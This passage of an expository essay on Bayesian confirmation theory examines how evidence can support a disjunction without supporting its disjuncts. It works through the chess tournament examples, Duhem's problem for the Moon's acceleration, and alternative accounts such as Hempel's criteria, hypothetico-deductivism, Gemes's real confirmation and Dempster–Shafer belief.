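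One can also get the reversed case by keeping the evidence and negating the hypotheses. Salmon points out that a man's victory raises the probabilities of "a local player wins" and "a junior wins" from 0.5 to 0.6 each, but lowers that of "a local junior wins" from 0.3 to 0.2. The negations of these claims are, respectively, "an out-of-towner wins", "a senior wins" and "an out-of-towner or a senior wins". So evidence that supports two hypotheses but undermines their conjunction also undermines each hypothesis's negation and supports the disjunction of the negations. Both descriptions are of the same change in probabilities, though people may find one more surprising than the other.

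Atkinson, Peijnenburg and Kuipers (2009), in *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses*, study another variant, in which evidence lowers the probability of each of two hypotheses but raises the probability of their conjunction. In their story, a researcher claims to have found such evidence and applies for a grant to pursue it, but the reviewer replies that any calculation with this result must contain a mistake. Atkinson and colleagues prove the reviewer wrong by working out a range of probabilities that produce it.

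In one case from that range, each hypothesis has a prior of 0.54 and their conjunction has a prior of 0.36. The evidence shows that the hypotheses are either both true or both false, and all three probabilities become 0.50. If we negate the hypotheses and suppose that the evidence turned out the other way, only the disjunction gains. "The first hypothesis is false" and "the second hypothesis is false" each fall from 0.46 to 0.44, while "at least one of them is false" rises from 0.64 to 0.72.

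As with rivals, the result doesn't depend on how one measures support. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the result may also help explain a well-known error, in which people judge a conjunction to be more probable than one of its conjuncts. A conjunction can never be more probable than its conjuncts, but it can get more support, and people asked about probability may be judging support instead.

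### The agglomeration theorem

Support "agglomerates" over conjunction if evidence that supports each of two hypotheses also supports their conjunction. Incremental support does not always agglomerate. Learning that a card is red supports "it is a heart" and "it is a diamond", but not their conjunction, since no card is both. Koscholke (2024), in *A New Condition for Agglomeration in Bayesian Confirmation*, proves that support does agglomerate if the evidence also raises the probability that both hypotheses are false.

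The proof needs only the identity. If "neither A nor B" gains probability, "A or B" loses it. If A and B each gain while "A or B" loses, the identity requires "A and B" to gain as well. Koscholke uses an urn of ten balls to show that these conditions are consistent. The balls divide by colour, size and cleanliness in the same proportions as Carnap's ten players divide by sex, residence and age.

The theorem has a counterpart that applies here, because the opposite evidence reverses every change. If evidence lowers the probability of A and of B but raises that of "A or B", it must lower that of "A and B". This also follows directly from the identity, which covers the coin example too, where the probabilities of A and B stay the same.

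Koscholke finds the theorem hard to explain, because it seems that evidence that both hypotheses are false should not also be evidence that both are true. In his version of the pneumonia example, a researcher tells Jones that his lab results support "viral", "bacterial", "neither" and "both". Jones is understandably confused, but the researcher has not mentioned that the results strongly undermine "exactly one". "Both" and "neither" gain the probability that "exactly one" loses, much as they would if the results showed that the two kinds of pneumonia tend to occur together.

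When a disjunction gains and neither disjunct does, probability moves from "both" and "neither" to "exactly one". The report about the coins is an example, since "they landed differently" means that exactly one landed heads.

The evidence must therefore change the probabilistic relationship between A and B. Suppose they are independent both before and after the evidence comes in. The probability of "neither" is then P(not A) × P(not B). If neither A nor B becomes more probable, neither factor falls, so "neither" cannot become less probable and "A or B" cannot become more probable. The coins start out independent, but after the report, anyone who learns how one landed can infer how the other did.

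Koscholke also shows that his effect cannot occur if A and B are independent given E and independent given "not E", and the same holds for the reversed case. Such hypotheses may be correlated, but only because E bears on both. For instance, a fever and a rash may be connected only because an infection can cause both. Evidence that the patient doesn't have the infection then makes a fever, a rash, and "a fever or a rash" all less likely.

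### How often it happens

To estimate how common his effect is, Koscholke randomly generated ten million probability functions, each assigning a probability to every combination of E, A and B being true or false. E raised the probabilities of A, of B and of "neither A nor B" in about 2.5 percent of all the functions, and in about 10 percent of those in which it raised the probabilities of both A and B.

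These figures apply to the reversed case only if the sampling treats E and "not E" alike. Koscholke doesn't specify how he drew the functions, but the obvious method is to make every assignment of probabilities to the eight combinations of truth values equally likely. Exchanging E and "not E" then only relabels the combinations, so both cases must be equally common. The exact frequencies under this method are 1/40 and 1/10, which agree with his results, so he very probably used it or an equivalent one.

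These frequencies come from comparing the probabilities of "A only", "B only", "both" and "neither" given E with their probabilities given "not E". In three-fifths of cases, two of the four are higher given E and two are lower. There are six equally common ways to choose the two that are higher, and in each of them, any of the four is equally likely to show the smallest difference. The disjunction gains while both disjuncts lose exactly when "A only" and "B only" are the two that are higher and "neither" shows the smallest difference. This happens in 3/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/40 of all cases. Evidence lowers the probabilities of both A and B in a quarter of all cases, so the disjunction gains in a tenth of those.

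The 2.5 percent covers only one direction. Counting both, the disjunction moves in the opposite direction to both disjuncts in 5 percent of all cases, which is still 10 percent of the cases in which the disjuncts move the same way. Simpson's paradox, in which evidence supports a hypothesis within each of two subgroups but not in the population as a whole, occurred in only about 0.83 percent of cases in Koscholke's simulation.

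These figures show that the effect doesn't require very carefully chosen probabilities, but they don't show how often it occurs in science. Real hypotheses and evidence don't correspond to randomly drawn probability functions, and people often choose them because of how they are related. For example, a test designed to show whether exactly one of two hypotheses is true is far more likely to produce the effect than a random function is.

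### Which claims count as the disjuncts

We can divide any disjunction of overlapping hypotheses, "A or B", into three incompatible cells: "A only", "B only" and "both". The disjunction is true exactly when one of the cells is, so at least one cell must gain probability whenever the disjunction does.

| Claim | Two coins, which landed differently | Tournament, which a man wins |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.25 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
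| B only | 0.25 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| Both | 0.25 → 0 | 0.3 → 0 |
| A or B | 0.75 → 1 | 0.7 → 0.8 |

If "A or B" gains but neither A nor B does, then "A only" and "B only" must each gain at least as much as the disjunction. "A or B" is true when either A or "B only" is true, and these cannot both be true, so the disjunction's gain is the sum of theirs. Since A does not gain, "B only" must gain at least as much as the disjunction. The same argument works with A and B exchanged. In the tournament, "out-of-town junior" and "local senior" each gain 0.2, twice as much as the disjunction.

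So evidence never supports a disjunction in the incremental sense without also supporting something more specific, though A and B may not be among the specific claims it supports. Whether it supports a disjunct can depend on how the disjunction is divided. "At least one coin landed heads" is equivalent to "the first coin landed heads, or the coins landed differently". The report supports the second of these disjuncts, raising its probability from 1/2 to 1.

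This makes it risky to draw philosophical conclusions from how a hypothesis can be divided. In 1983 Popper and David Miller argued that evidence never really gives inductive support to a hypothesis that goes beyond that evidence. As *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* recounts, they wrote a hypothesis H as the conjunction of "H or E" and "H or not E". E entails the first conjunct, so they took the second to be the part of H that goes beyond E. E lowers the probability of that part unless E was already certain or makes H certain.

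In the tournament, let H be "an out-of-towner or a senior wins" and E be "a man wins". E raises the probability of H by 0.1. Popper and Miller divide H into "H or E", which gains 0.2, and "H or not E", which loses 0.1. They take the second part to be what goes beyond the evidence, so that part seems to lose support. Dunn and Hellman replied by dividing H into two mutually exclusive parts, "H and E" and "H and not E". The first gains 0.4 and the second, which E refutes, loses 0.3, so all the support seems to come from a part that E doesn't entail. The changes add up to 0.1 in both divisions, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. Richard Jeffrey objected that Popper and Miller had misidentified what goes beyond the evidence. If H says that every object in a series has some property and E says that the first n have it, the natural candidate is the claim that the rest have it too.

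The effect therefore doesn't show that a disjunction can gain support that no narrower claim shares. But we can't always replace A and B with the cells, because A and B may be the claims that matter. Someone who has bet on an out-of-towner has a worse bet after hearing that a man won, even though "out-of-town junior" has become more probable. Similarly, a researcher may want to know whether one part of a neural network can do a certain job, regardless of whether another part can do it too.

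Which division to use depends on the decision. If an antiviral drug would help Jones whether or not he also has bacterial pneumonia, his doctor needs the probability that he has viral pneumonia, and "viral only" is too narrow for that. If she is deciding whether one drug will be enough, she needs to distinguish "viral only", "bacterial only" and "both". A negative result on Salmon's test makes it slightly less probable that Jones needs the antiviral and slightly more probable that a single drug will cure him.

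## When a failed prediction refutes two assumptions together but neither alone

Astronomers who compared ancient records of eclipses with modern observations found that the Moon seemed to be speeding up very slowly. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace used Newton's theory of gravitation to explain this as an effect of the gradual change in the shape of the Earth's orbit. In 1853 John Couch Adams showed in *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion* that Laplace's calculation was incomplete. Once astronomers had corrected the calculation, Newton's theory accounted for only about half of the acceleration.

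The failed prediction depended on both Newton's theory (T) and an auxiliary assumption (A), that nothing else noticeably affected the Moon's apparent motion. Astronomers timed the Moon by the Earth's rotation, so any slowing of that rotation by tidal friction would make the Moon appear to speed up even if it did not. Together, T and A entailed a smaller acceleration than the observed one, so the observation proved that T was false or A was false, without proving either disjunct.

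The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point in 1906. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, quotes his remark that a failed experiment shows there is an error somewhere among the propositions behind the prediction, "but where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". A physicist who blames the proposition she hoped to refute is taking all the others for granted, so her conclusion is only as good as her confidence in them. The Duhem–Quine thesis, as Gershman (2019) describes it, goes further and holds that there is no way to assign the blame, because hypotheses can be tested only as a group.

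### A refutation that raises both assumptions

A theory and an auxiliary assumption can both be false, so "T is false" and "A is false" are overlapping hypotheses. Salmon shows how strange the results can be by changing the line-up of Carnap's chess tournament. Ten players again have equal chances of winning:

| | Local players | Out-of-towners |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | W | M, M |
| Seniors | M, M | M, W, W, W, W |

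Let L be "a local player wins" and J be "a junior wins". The evidence is that a man wins. The only local junior is a woman, so this refutes "L and J", just as the Moon's acceleration refuted "T and A". But it raises the probability of L and the probability of J.

| Claim | Prior | Given that a man wins |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| J | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| L and J | 0.1 | 0 |
| L is false | 0.7 | 0.6 |
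| J is false | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Both are false | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| At least one is false | 0.9 | 1 |

The news eliminates one player whose victory would have made both hypotheses true, but it also eliminates four whose victory would have made both false. The second effect is larger, so "L is false" and "J is false" each become less probable, even though "at least one is false" becomes certain. The identity for overlapping hypotheses allows this because the probability of "both are false" falls so much. With a threshold of 0.9, the evidence supports the disjunction in both the incremental and the high-probability sense, and supports neither disjunct in either sense.

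Salmon imagines a scientist named Smith who tells his wife that his experiment had a negative result. She is relieved to hear that he can blame an auxiliary hypothesis. He then gives her the better news that the result confirmed both his own hypothesis and the auxiliaries.

The failed prediction can have raised the probabilities of both Smith's hypothesis and his auxiliaries only if their prior probabilities added up to less than 1. This is because the two cannot both be true after the refutation, so their probabilities then add up to at most 1. One would hope that assumptions used to test something else are probable to begin with, but if Smith's auxiliaries started at 0.9, his hypothesis must have started below 0.1. Salmon doesn't think this rules the case out, since perhaps every interesting general hypothesis starts with a very low probability.

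The limit also loosens quickly when a prediction depends on more than two assumptions. If n assumptions cannot all be true, their probabilities can add up to as much as n − 1. Suppose there are ten assumptions, with a probability of 0.2 that all are true, 0.1 that all are false, and 0.7 that exactly one is false, each being equally likely to be the false one. Each assumption then has a prior probability of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.83. A result showing that exactly one is false refutes the conjunction of all ten but raises the probability of each to 0.9. So a scientist can be certain that at least one of her assumptions is false and still have good reason to trust each one individually.

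### Dorling's division of the blame

None of this shows an astronomer whether Newton's theory or the assumption about the tides is false. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used the Moon's acceleration to argue that we can answer such questions with Bayes' theorem. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982) simplifies the argument.

Dorling gives T a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, as rough guesses at what an astronomer of the time believed, and treats the two assumptions as independent. If A is false, some neglected influence is at work, and the observed acceleration is about as likely whether or not Newton was right. If A is true and T is false, only a rival theory of gravitation could explain the acceleration. But most serious rivals also predicted no long-term acceleration of this kind, and those that did tended to predict one that was far too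 large. Dorling estimates that theories predicting roughly the right effect accounted for only about 2 percent of the probability that T is false.

Only the ratios of the likelihoods matter, so the two cases in which A is false can each have a likelihood of 1.

| Combination | Prior | Relative likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
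| T true, A false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

The observation contradicted a prediction of Newton's theory, but it lowers the probability of the theory (T) only from 0.9 to 0.897. It lowers the probability of the other assumption (A) from 0.6 to 0.003.

Dorling shows that T's survival depends much less on its higher prior than on the lack of rivals. If we swap the priors, so that T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56 while A drops to 0.067. A refutation can therefore lower the more probable assumption more than the other. In another of Salmon's examples, evidence refutes a conjunction but raises the probability of both conjuncts and reverses their order, taking one from 0.1 to 0.2 and the other from 0.05 to 0.8.

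It is much harder to blame an auxiliary assumption instead of the theory when plausible rival theories predict the result that the theory got wrong. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Most rival theories suggested that living standards would improve, so the failed prediction counted heavily against Marx's theory.

Mayo calls all this a homework problem, in which the scientists' verdict is given and the task is to find probabilities that produce it. Someone who swapped T and A throughout, including in the likelihoods, would blame Newton's theory by the same theorem. She also questions the prior of 0.9 for T, which leaves only 0.1 for the catch-all, the hypothesis that some other theory is true, including any that nobody has thought of yet. It is even harder to say how probable the evidence is given the catch-all. Mayo quotes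 Salmon's comment that to answer this "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science".

She also distinguishes having positive grounds for blaming A from merely lacking grounds to rule out an error in A. In her view, the Moon's acceleration at best left astronomers without grounds to rule out an error in A, and a posterior of 0.003 wrongly implies that they had positive grounds for blaming it. Astronomers in that position should accept only the disjunction until somebody has tested A separately.

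Mayo is right that the theorem's inputs must come from elsewhere, but the calculation shows how much depends on each of them. If we keep Dorling's priors and let the 2 percent vary anywhere between 0 and 100, the posterior of T stays between 0.78 and 0.90 and that of A never exceeds 0.13. Two astronomers who disagreed completely about the unconceived rivals would therefore still agree that A was more likely than T to be false, provided they accepted the other numbers. The remaining disagreement is about A's prior probability, which they could investigate.

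### Strevens's formula

Michael Strevens argues in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) that the standard solution begs the question against those who think the problem has no solution. His alternative considers only what follows from the refutation of "T and A", and sets aside whatever else the result may reveal. The probability of T then becomes

P(T | not both) = P(T) × [1 − P(A | T)] / [1 − P(A | T) × P(T)]

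The numerator is the probability that T is true and A is false, the only case in which T can be true after the failed prediction. The denominator is the probability that T and A are not both true. With Dorling's priors, the probability of T falls to 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46 = 0.783, and that of A falls to 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46 = 0.130. When T and A are independent, the assumption with the higher prior always has the higher posterior. The formula does not require an estimate of how well unknown rivals would explain the result.

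Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's idealization is far stronger than it looks. His formula gives the correct posterior for T only if the result is exactly as probable when T is false as when T is true and A is false. In the Moon's case these probabilities are about 0.41 and 1, so the condition fails. Strevens replied, in essence, that the formula was meant to isolate the part of the result's effect due to the refutation, not to give the total effect.

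We can test both claims by updating first on the fact that at least one of the two assumptions is false, and then on the rest of the evidence.

| Assumption | Prior | After the bare refutation | After all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, Dorling's priors | 0.9 | 0.783 | 0.897 |
| A, Dorling's priors | 0.6 | 0.130 | 0.003 |
| T, priors exchanged | 0.6 | 0.130 | 0.560 |
| A, priors exchanged | 0.9 | 0.783 | 0.067 |
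| L (and J), chess tournament | 0.3 | 0.222 | 0.4 |

With the priors exchanged, most of the blame falls on T given the refutation alone, but nearly all of it falls on A given the full evidence. In practice, this favours Fitelson and Waterman, because a scientist who used only the middle column would suspect the wrong assumption. Strevens's separation is still useful because it shows where the surprising results come from.

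The refutation alone never raises the probability of either assumption, whatever their priors and whether or not they are independent, because the fraction in the formula cannot exceed 1. Someone who learns only that "T is false or A is false" should raise the probability of each disjunct, unless the disjunction was already certain. The same holds for any disjunction whose disjuncts have some prior probability, since P(A | A or B) is P(A) divided by P(A or B). Evidence can therefore establish a disjunction without incrementally supporting either disjunct only if it carries more information than the disjunction. A report that at least one of two coins landed heads would have raised the probability of heads for each coin from 1/2 to 2/3. The report that they landed differently left it at 1/2 because it also ruled out two heads.

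### Evidence that moves the blame

If astronomers had proved A, by showing that nothing was affecting the Earth's rotation or the Moon's apparent motion, they would have refuted T, since A and T could not both be true. Proving A false, on Dorling's numbers, would have returned T's probability to exactly 0.9, its value before the prediction failed, without proving T. This is because once A is false, the acceleration is no more likely under Newton's theory than under its rivals. Treating the discovery of tidal friction as a vindication of Newton would therefore be affirming a disjunct, as in the example of Jefferson and Adams.

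Observations of the Sun and planets can distinguish the two explanations. Astronomers timed these bodies by the Earth's rotation too, so if that rotation is slowing, they should also appear to speed up. An error in the theory of the Moon's orbit would give no reason to expect this. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones analysed modern observations of the Sun, Mercury and Venus and found the apparent accelerations that a slowing Earth would produce, so A was the false assumption.

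Dorling states A as the assumption that tides, permanent winds, the formation of mountains and changes in the upper atmosphere all have too little influence to matter. "A is false" is therefore also a disjunction, and a slowing Earth does not by itself show which influence is responsible. Murray (1957), in *The Secular Acceleration of the Moon, and the Lunar Tidal Couple*, combined Spencer Jones's results with Harold Jeffreys's theory of tidal friction and found that the ocean tides would have to dissipate three times as much energy as Jeffreys had calculated from data on shallow seas.

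Mayo prefers to deal with Duhem's problem by testing the auxiliary separately, with methods that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the theory. The observations of the Sun are a good example of such a test. They can also be used with Dorling's method, since they should change an astronomer's probability for A.

Sometimes scientists reject the theory instead, as they did with Mercury. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. He had explained a similar discrepancy in Uranus's orbit by rejecting the assumption that there were no further planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the position he had calculated. For Mercury he proposed another unseen body, later named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, which made the auxiliary assumption that no such body existed more and more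 probable. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the discrepancy without an extra planet.

Dorling's formula illustrates why both developments were needed. If T's prior stays at 0.9 and the searches raise the auxiliary's prior from 0.6 to 0.99, T's posterior is still 0.75 when theories that explain the result hold only 2 percent of the rivals' probability. If a successful rival raises that share to 100 percent but the auxiliary's prior stays at 0.6, T's posterior is 0.78. With both changes, it falls to 0.08.

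## How other accounts of support treat disjunctions

So far, support has meant either a high probability or an increase in probability. In the 1940s Hempel tried to define support using logic alone, and others have since proposed numerical theories in which the support for rival hypotheses need not add up as probabilities do. In some of these accounts, evidence can support a disjunction of rivals without giving any support to either of them. This can't happen when support means an increase in probability.

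### Hempel's conditions

Hempel's *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)* (1945) sets out conditions that any definition of support should satisfy. The entailment condition requires that an observation report support whatever it entails, so "this object is black" supports "this object is black or grey". The special consequence condition requires that a report that supports a hypothesis also support everything the hypothesis entails. A entails "A or B", so whatever supports A must also support "A or B".

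Incremental support violates the second condition. In Carnap's tournament, a woman's victory supported "an out-of-towner wins" but undermined "an out-of-towner or a senior wins". Gemes points out in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation* that such a failure occurs whenever E supports H without making it certain, because E then undermines "H or not E", a consequence of H and the disjunction that Popper and Miller used. This disjunction is false only if E is true and H is false, and learning E makes that more likely.

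High-probability support does satisfy the condition, because a disjunction is at least as probable as each disjunct. But *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* notes that Hempel can't have had this kind of support in mind. He wanted the sighting of one black raven to support "all ravens are black", which would usually still be improbable afterwards.

Under the special consequence condition, evidence that supports a disjunct also supports the disjunction. A rule that evidence for a disjunction supports every disjunct would be absurd. "This is a raven" entails "this is a raven or Hooke's law holds", so it supports that disjunction, and under the rule it would also support Hooke's law, which is about springs. Hempel also used a raven and Hooke's law to reject the general principle that evidence for a hypothesis supports any stronger hypothesis. The disjunction example does not refute the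 weaker rule that evidence for a disjunction must support at least one disjunct, since "this is a raven" supports the first disjunct.

When the disjuncts contradict each other, Hempel's conditions conflict even with the weaker rule. Under his consistency condition, evidence cannot support two hypotheses that contradict each other. The lock's record, with the background assumptions, entails "Ada or Ben took the box" and so supports it. The record cannot support both "Ada took it" and "Ben took it", and nothing in it favours one over the other, so a definition of support that treats them alike must count the record as supporting neither.

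Whether this verdict is right depends on the consistency condition, which many people find too strict. Hempel raised the objection that incompatible curves can fit the same measurements. He kept the condition partly because it limits how strong a hypothesis the evidence can support, and he left open whether a good definition could do without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the condition follows from the special consequence condition together with the assumption that evidence supports a hypothesis exactly when it counts against the hypothesis's negation. Anyone who wants to allow evidence to support two incompatible hypotheses at once must therefore reject either the special consequence condition or that assumption.

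### One marble from a bag

Hempel also proposed a definition, the satisfaction criterion. The "development" of a hypothesis for some objects is what the hypothesis would amount to if only those objects existed. For two ravens, the development of "all ravens are black" is "the first is black and the second is black". A report directly supports a hypothesis if it entails the hypothesis's development for the objects the report mentions. The report also supports anything that follows from the claims it directly supports.

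Suppose a colour-blind inspector draws one marble from a bag and can see that it is red or green, but not which. The development of a disjunction is the disjunction of its disjuncts' developments. So for this one marble, the development of the hypothesis "every marble is red, or every marble is green" is "the marble is red or the marble is green". This is exactly what the inspector reports, so her report directly supports the hypothesis.

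The report does not directly support "every marble is red", because it does not entail that hypothesis's development, "the marble is red". It does not support the hypothesis indirectly either. Suppose this marble is green and is the only object in the world. The report is then true, and so is every claim it directly supports, because in a world of one object a hypothesis is equivalent to its development. But "every marble is red" is false, so it cannot follow from those claims. The same argument with the colours swapped shows that the report does not support "every marble is green". On Hempel's definition, then, the inspector has evidence for the disjunction but for neither disjunct.

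This assumes that an either-or statement can be an observation report. In the main text of his 1945 paper, Hempel treats reports as conjunctions of simple statements such as "a is red", but he adds in a note that he does this only for convenience and that "a is P or a is Q" would also count as a report. Hempel (1943), in *A Purely Syntactical Definition of Confirmation*, had already allowed any statement without "all" or "some". The wider rule caused one problem, because a report can mention an object without giving any information about it, as in "a is red, and b is heavy or not heavy", and the criterion then gave different results for logically equivalent reports. Hempel fixed this by ignoring such objects. The fix doesn't affect the marble example, since the inspector's report does give information about the marble.

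Even a simple report can support a disjunction without supporting either disjunct. Suppose the inspector reports only that the marble is heavy. For one marble, the development of "every marble is red or no marble is red" is "it is red or it is not", a tautology that follows from any report. The report therefore supports the disjunction, but it supports neither "all are red" nor "none is". Hempel noticed that such a hypothesis becomes trivial for a single object. It is hard to see why the marble's weight should count as evidence about the colours.

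The support disappears if the inspector draws a second marble and again reports "red or green", even though the second marble fits the hypothesis as well as the first did. One marble could be red and the other green, so the two reports together do not entail the development of "every marble is red, or every marble is green".

Incremental support gives a more sensible result here. "Every marble is red" and "every marble is green" each entail that the first marble is red or green. Learning that it is red or green, rather than blue, therefore raises the probability of each generalization, provided that neither started with probability zero and that the marble was not already certain to be red or green.

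The satisfaction criterion also doesn't apply to much of science, because it counts a report as neither for nor against a hypothesis when the two share no descriptive terms, as with a description of spots in a telescope and Newton's law of gravitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark Glymour proposed adding auxiliary assumptions that connect the two vocabularies, but critics replied that this brings back difficulties found in the main rival account.

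### Support as successful prediction

Hypothetico-deductivism, a rival account, holds that evidence supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis predicts it. In its simplest form, the account says that evidence E supports hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, if H and K are consistent and together entail E, while K alone does not.

Each disjunct entails "A or B", so "A or B" can entail E only if A and B each entail E. Therefore, if both disjuncts are consistent with K, evidence supports the disjunction exactly when it supports both disjuncts, whether they are rivals or overlap.

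Evidence can also support one disjunct without supporting the disjunction. In the version of the antibiotics example where the second virus usually clears up by itself, the first virus guarantees that the patient will still be ill and the second doesn't. The failure of the antibiotics therefore supports "the first virus" but not "the first or the second virus". This violates Hempel's special consequence condition.

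The obvious objection is that, on this account, evidence can prove a hypothesis without supporting it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seeing a black swan would not support "there are black swans", because the existence of black swans doesn't entail that this swan is black. Likewise, in the storeroom case, Ada's guilt doesn't entail that Ben's card opened the door, and Ben's guilt doesn't entail that Ada's card did, so the lock's record supports neither accusation nor their disjunction.

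If the lock occasionally fails to record a card, the record makes "Ada or Ben" very probable without proving it. On the hypothetico-deductive account, the record still doesn't support it. So a hypothetico-deductivist can't answer the objection just by saying that what the evidence proves needs no further support, and that the account is meant for hypotheses that go beyond the evidence. The usual amendments don't help, because they add requirements and so can only take support away. Some require that the hypothesis's author did not use the evidence to construct it, and others that the hypothesis is simple or that it explains the evidence as well as entailing it.

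### Tacking by disjunction

A different problem arises when the disjunction is in the evidence instead of the hypothesis. If E supports H because H entails E, then "E or F" supports H too, whatever F may be, because H also entails "E or F". For example, general relativity entails that the Sun bends starlight, so it entails "the Sun bends starlight or it is raining in Pittsburgh". Someone who sees rain in Pittsburgh can infer this disjunction, and so would seem to have evidence for general relativity. Moretti (2004), in *Grimes on the tacking by disjunction problem*, calls this the tacking by disjunction problem and argues that an early solution by Thomas Grimes fails.

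Gemes replaces entailment with a narrower relation between a theory and the parts of its content. "E or F" follows from the theory but is not one of those parts, so its truth gives the theory no support. Theo Kuipers is more tolerant, at least about the companion problem of adding an irrelevant claim to the hypothesis. He accepts that the evidence supports the enlarged hypothesis but points out that it doesn't support the irrelevant claim by itself. Treating the rain example the same way would mean accepting that the disjunction supports relativity while noting that the rain doesn't.

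Moretti (2006), in *The Tacking by Disjunction Paradox*, finds both Gemes's and Kuipers's answers questionable, and argues that the paradox poses no difficulty for a Bayesian because she can insist on using her total evidence. For example, suppose H has a prior probability of 0.1 and entails E, which has a probability of 0.2, and F has a probability of 0.5 and is independent of both. The probability of "E or F" is then 0.6. If a reliable friend tells her only that E or F is true, she should raise the probability of H to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If she learns the disjunction by learning F, her total evidence is F, and the probability of H stays at 0.1.

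Moretti thinks the hypothetico-deductivist cannot use the same strategy. One likely obstacle is that anyone's total evidence includes much that a given theory does not entail, so if only total evidence could support a theory, most theories would have no support.

### Support for every part of a claim

Gemes also applies his notion of content to probabilistic support. In his parable, June's daughters Laura and Sophie have taken the bar exam. June's secretary, Bob, asked about the results but remembers only that Laura passed or Sophie failed. June is relieved because this raises the probability that both passed.

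Suppose each daughter had an even chance of passing, independently of the other. The table compares the effect of Bob's report with the effect of a report that the two daughters had the same result.

| Claim | Prior | Laura passed or Sophie failed | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both passed | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Laura passed | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Sophie passed | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Both passed or both failed | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |

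Bob's report gives incremental support to "both passed" but makes it less likely that Sophie passed. Gemes therefore defines "real confirmation" more strictly, requiring E to raise the probability of H and of every part of H's content. A consequence of H is part of its content if it is not a tautology and H has no stronger consequence that uses only the same basic statements. "Sophie passed" is part of the content of "both passed", but "Laura passed or Sophie failed" is not, because "both passed" also entails "Laura passed", which is stronger and uses no new basic statement.

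The narrow definition of content is essential. If every consequence of H counted as a part of H, "H or not E" would be a part. E lowers the probability of that disjunction unless it makes H certain, so E could never really confirm H without making H certain.

Gemes thinks that support for a claim would be much less interesting if it did not extend to the claim's parts. Evidence that Abe is a black raven raises the probability of "Abe is a black raven and all other ravens are pink", but it gives no reason to expect the other ravens to be pink. Gemes suggests that Hempel's special consequence condition was really meant to apply to parts. If the condition is restricted in this way, evidence for A need not support "A or B", because "A or B" is not part of A. The woman's victory in the chess tournament is then no longer a counterexample.

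On this account, evidence can support a disjunction of rivals without supporting either. "Both passed" and "both failed" are rivals. The report that the sisters had the same result makes the disjunction of the two certain and raises each from 1/4 to 1/2, so each gets incremental support. But the report changes neither the probability that Laura passed nor the probability that Sophie passed, so it really confirms neither "both passed" nor "both failed". It really confirms the disjunction, whose only content part is itself.

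This conclusion depends on treating each daughter's result as a basic statement. If a language had a single basic term for "both passed", the claim would have no separate parts and the report would really confirm it. June has a good reason to treat the results separately, since she wants to know about each daughter, but the probabilities alone don't determine which description to use.

### Likelihoods without priors

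Likelihoodists, such as the statistician Richard Royall, accept the law of likelihood but assess evidence without prior probabilities. They hold that evidence can only favour one hypothesis over another. Disjunctions are awkward for them because the likelihood of a disjunction of rival hypotheses is an average of their likelihoods, weighted by their priors.

Suppose a patient is still ill, and the probability of this is 1 given virus A, 0.1 given virus B and 0.5 given bacterium C. If A and B have equal weights, the likelihood of "A or B" is 0.55, so the illness favours the disjunction over C. If B has three times A's weight, the likelihood is 0.325, so the illness favours C. Without priors or known frequencies to supply the weights, a likelihoodist cannot say which hypothesis the evidence favours.

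The likelihood of a disjunction of two mutually exclusive hypotheses is a weighted average of their likelihoods. Whatever the weights, this average lies between the two likelihoods, so evidence can't favour the disjunction over C unless it favours at least one disjunct over C. When the disjuncts overlap, evidence can favour the disjunction over C without favouring either disjunct over C, if known chances supply the weights. For example, the report that two fair coins landed differently has a likelihood of 2/3 given that at least one landed heads, but only 1/2 given that a particular coin did. Now suppose the coins may instead have been a linked pair, which lands differently six times in ten. The report favours "the pair was fair and at least one coin landed heads" over "the pair was linked", but it favours "the pair was linked" over "the pair was fair and the first coin landed heads", and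 likewise for the second coin.

Statisticians often avoid the weights by giving a composite hypothesis the highest likelihood among its members. A disjunction then has the same likelihood as its better disjunct, so evidence never supports it without supporting that disjunct equally. The drawback is that this rule doesn't penalize vagueness. A doctor who listed every known disease would do as well as one who named only the right one.

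### Belief that stays with the disjunction

The Bayesian account forces any probability given to "Ada or Ben" to be shared between Ada and Ben. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory without this requirement. It distributes a total "mass" of 1 among sets of possibilities as well as single ones, and mass on a set does not have to be divided among its members. The belief in a claim is the sum of the masses on everything that entails it:

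Bel(A) = sum of m(X) for every X that entails A

Suppose the lock keeps no record, but a guard testifies that the thief was Ada or Ben. The chance that he is reliable, and therefore right, is 0.9. If he is unreliable, his testimony is uninformative. The theory assigns a mass of 0.9 to "Ada or Ben" and 0.1 to "one of the ten employees". A Bayesian who also gives the disjunction a probability of 0.9, and has no reason to prefer either suspect, gives each a probability of 0.45.

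| Claim | Bayesian probability | Dempster–Shafer belief | Range of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada or Ben | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Ada | 0.45 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
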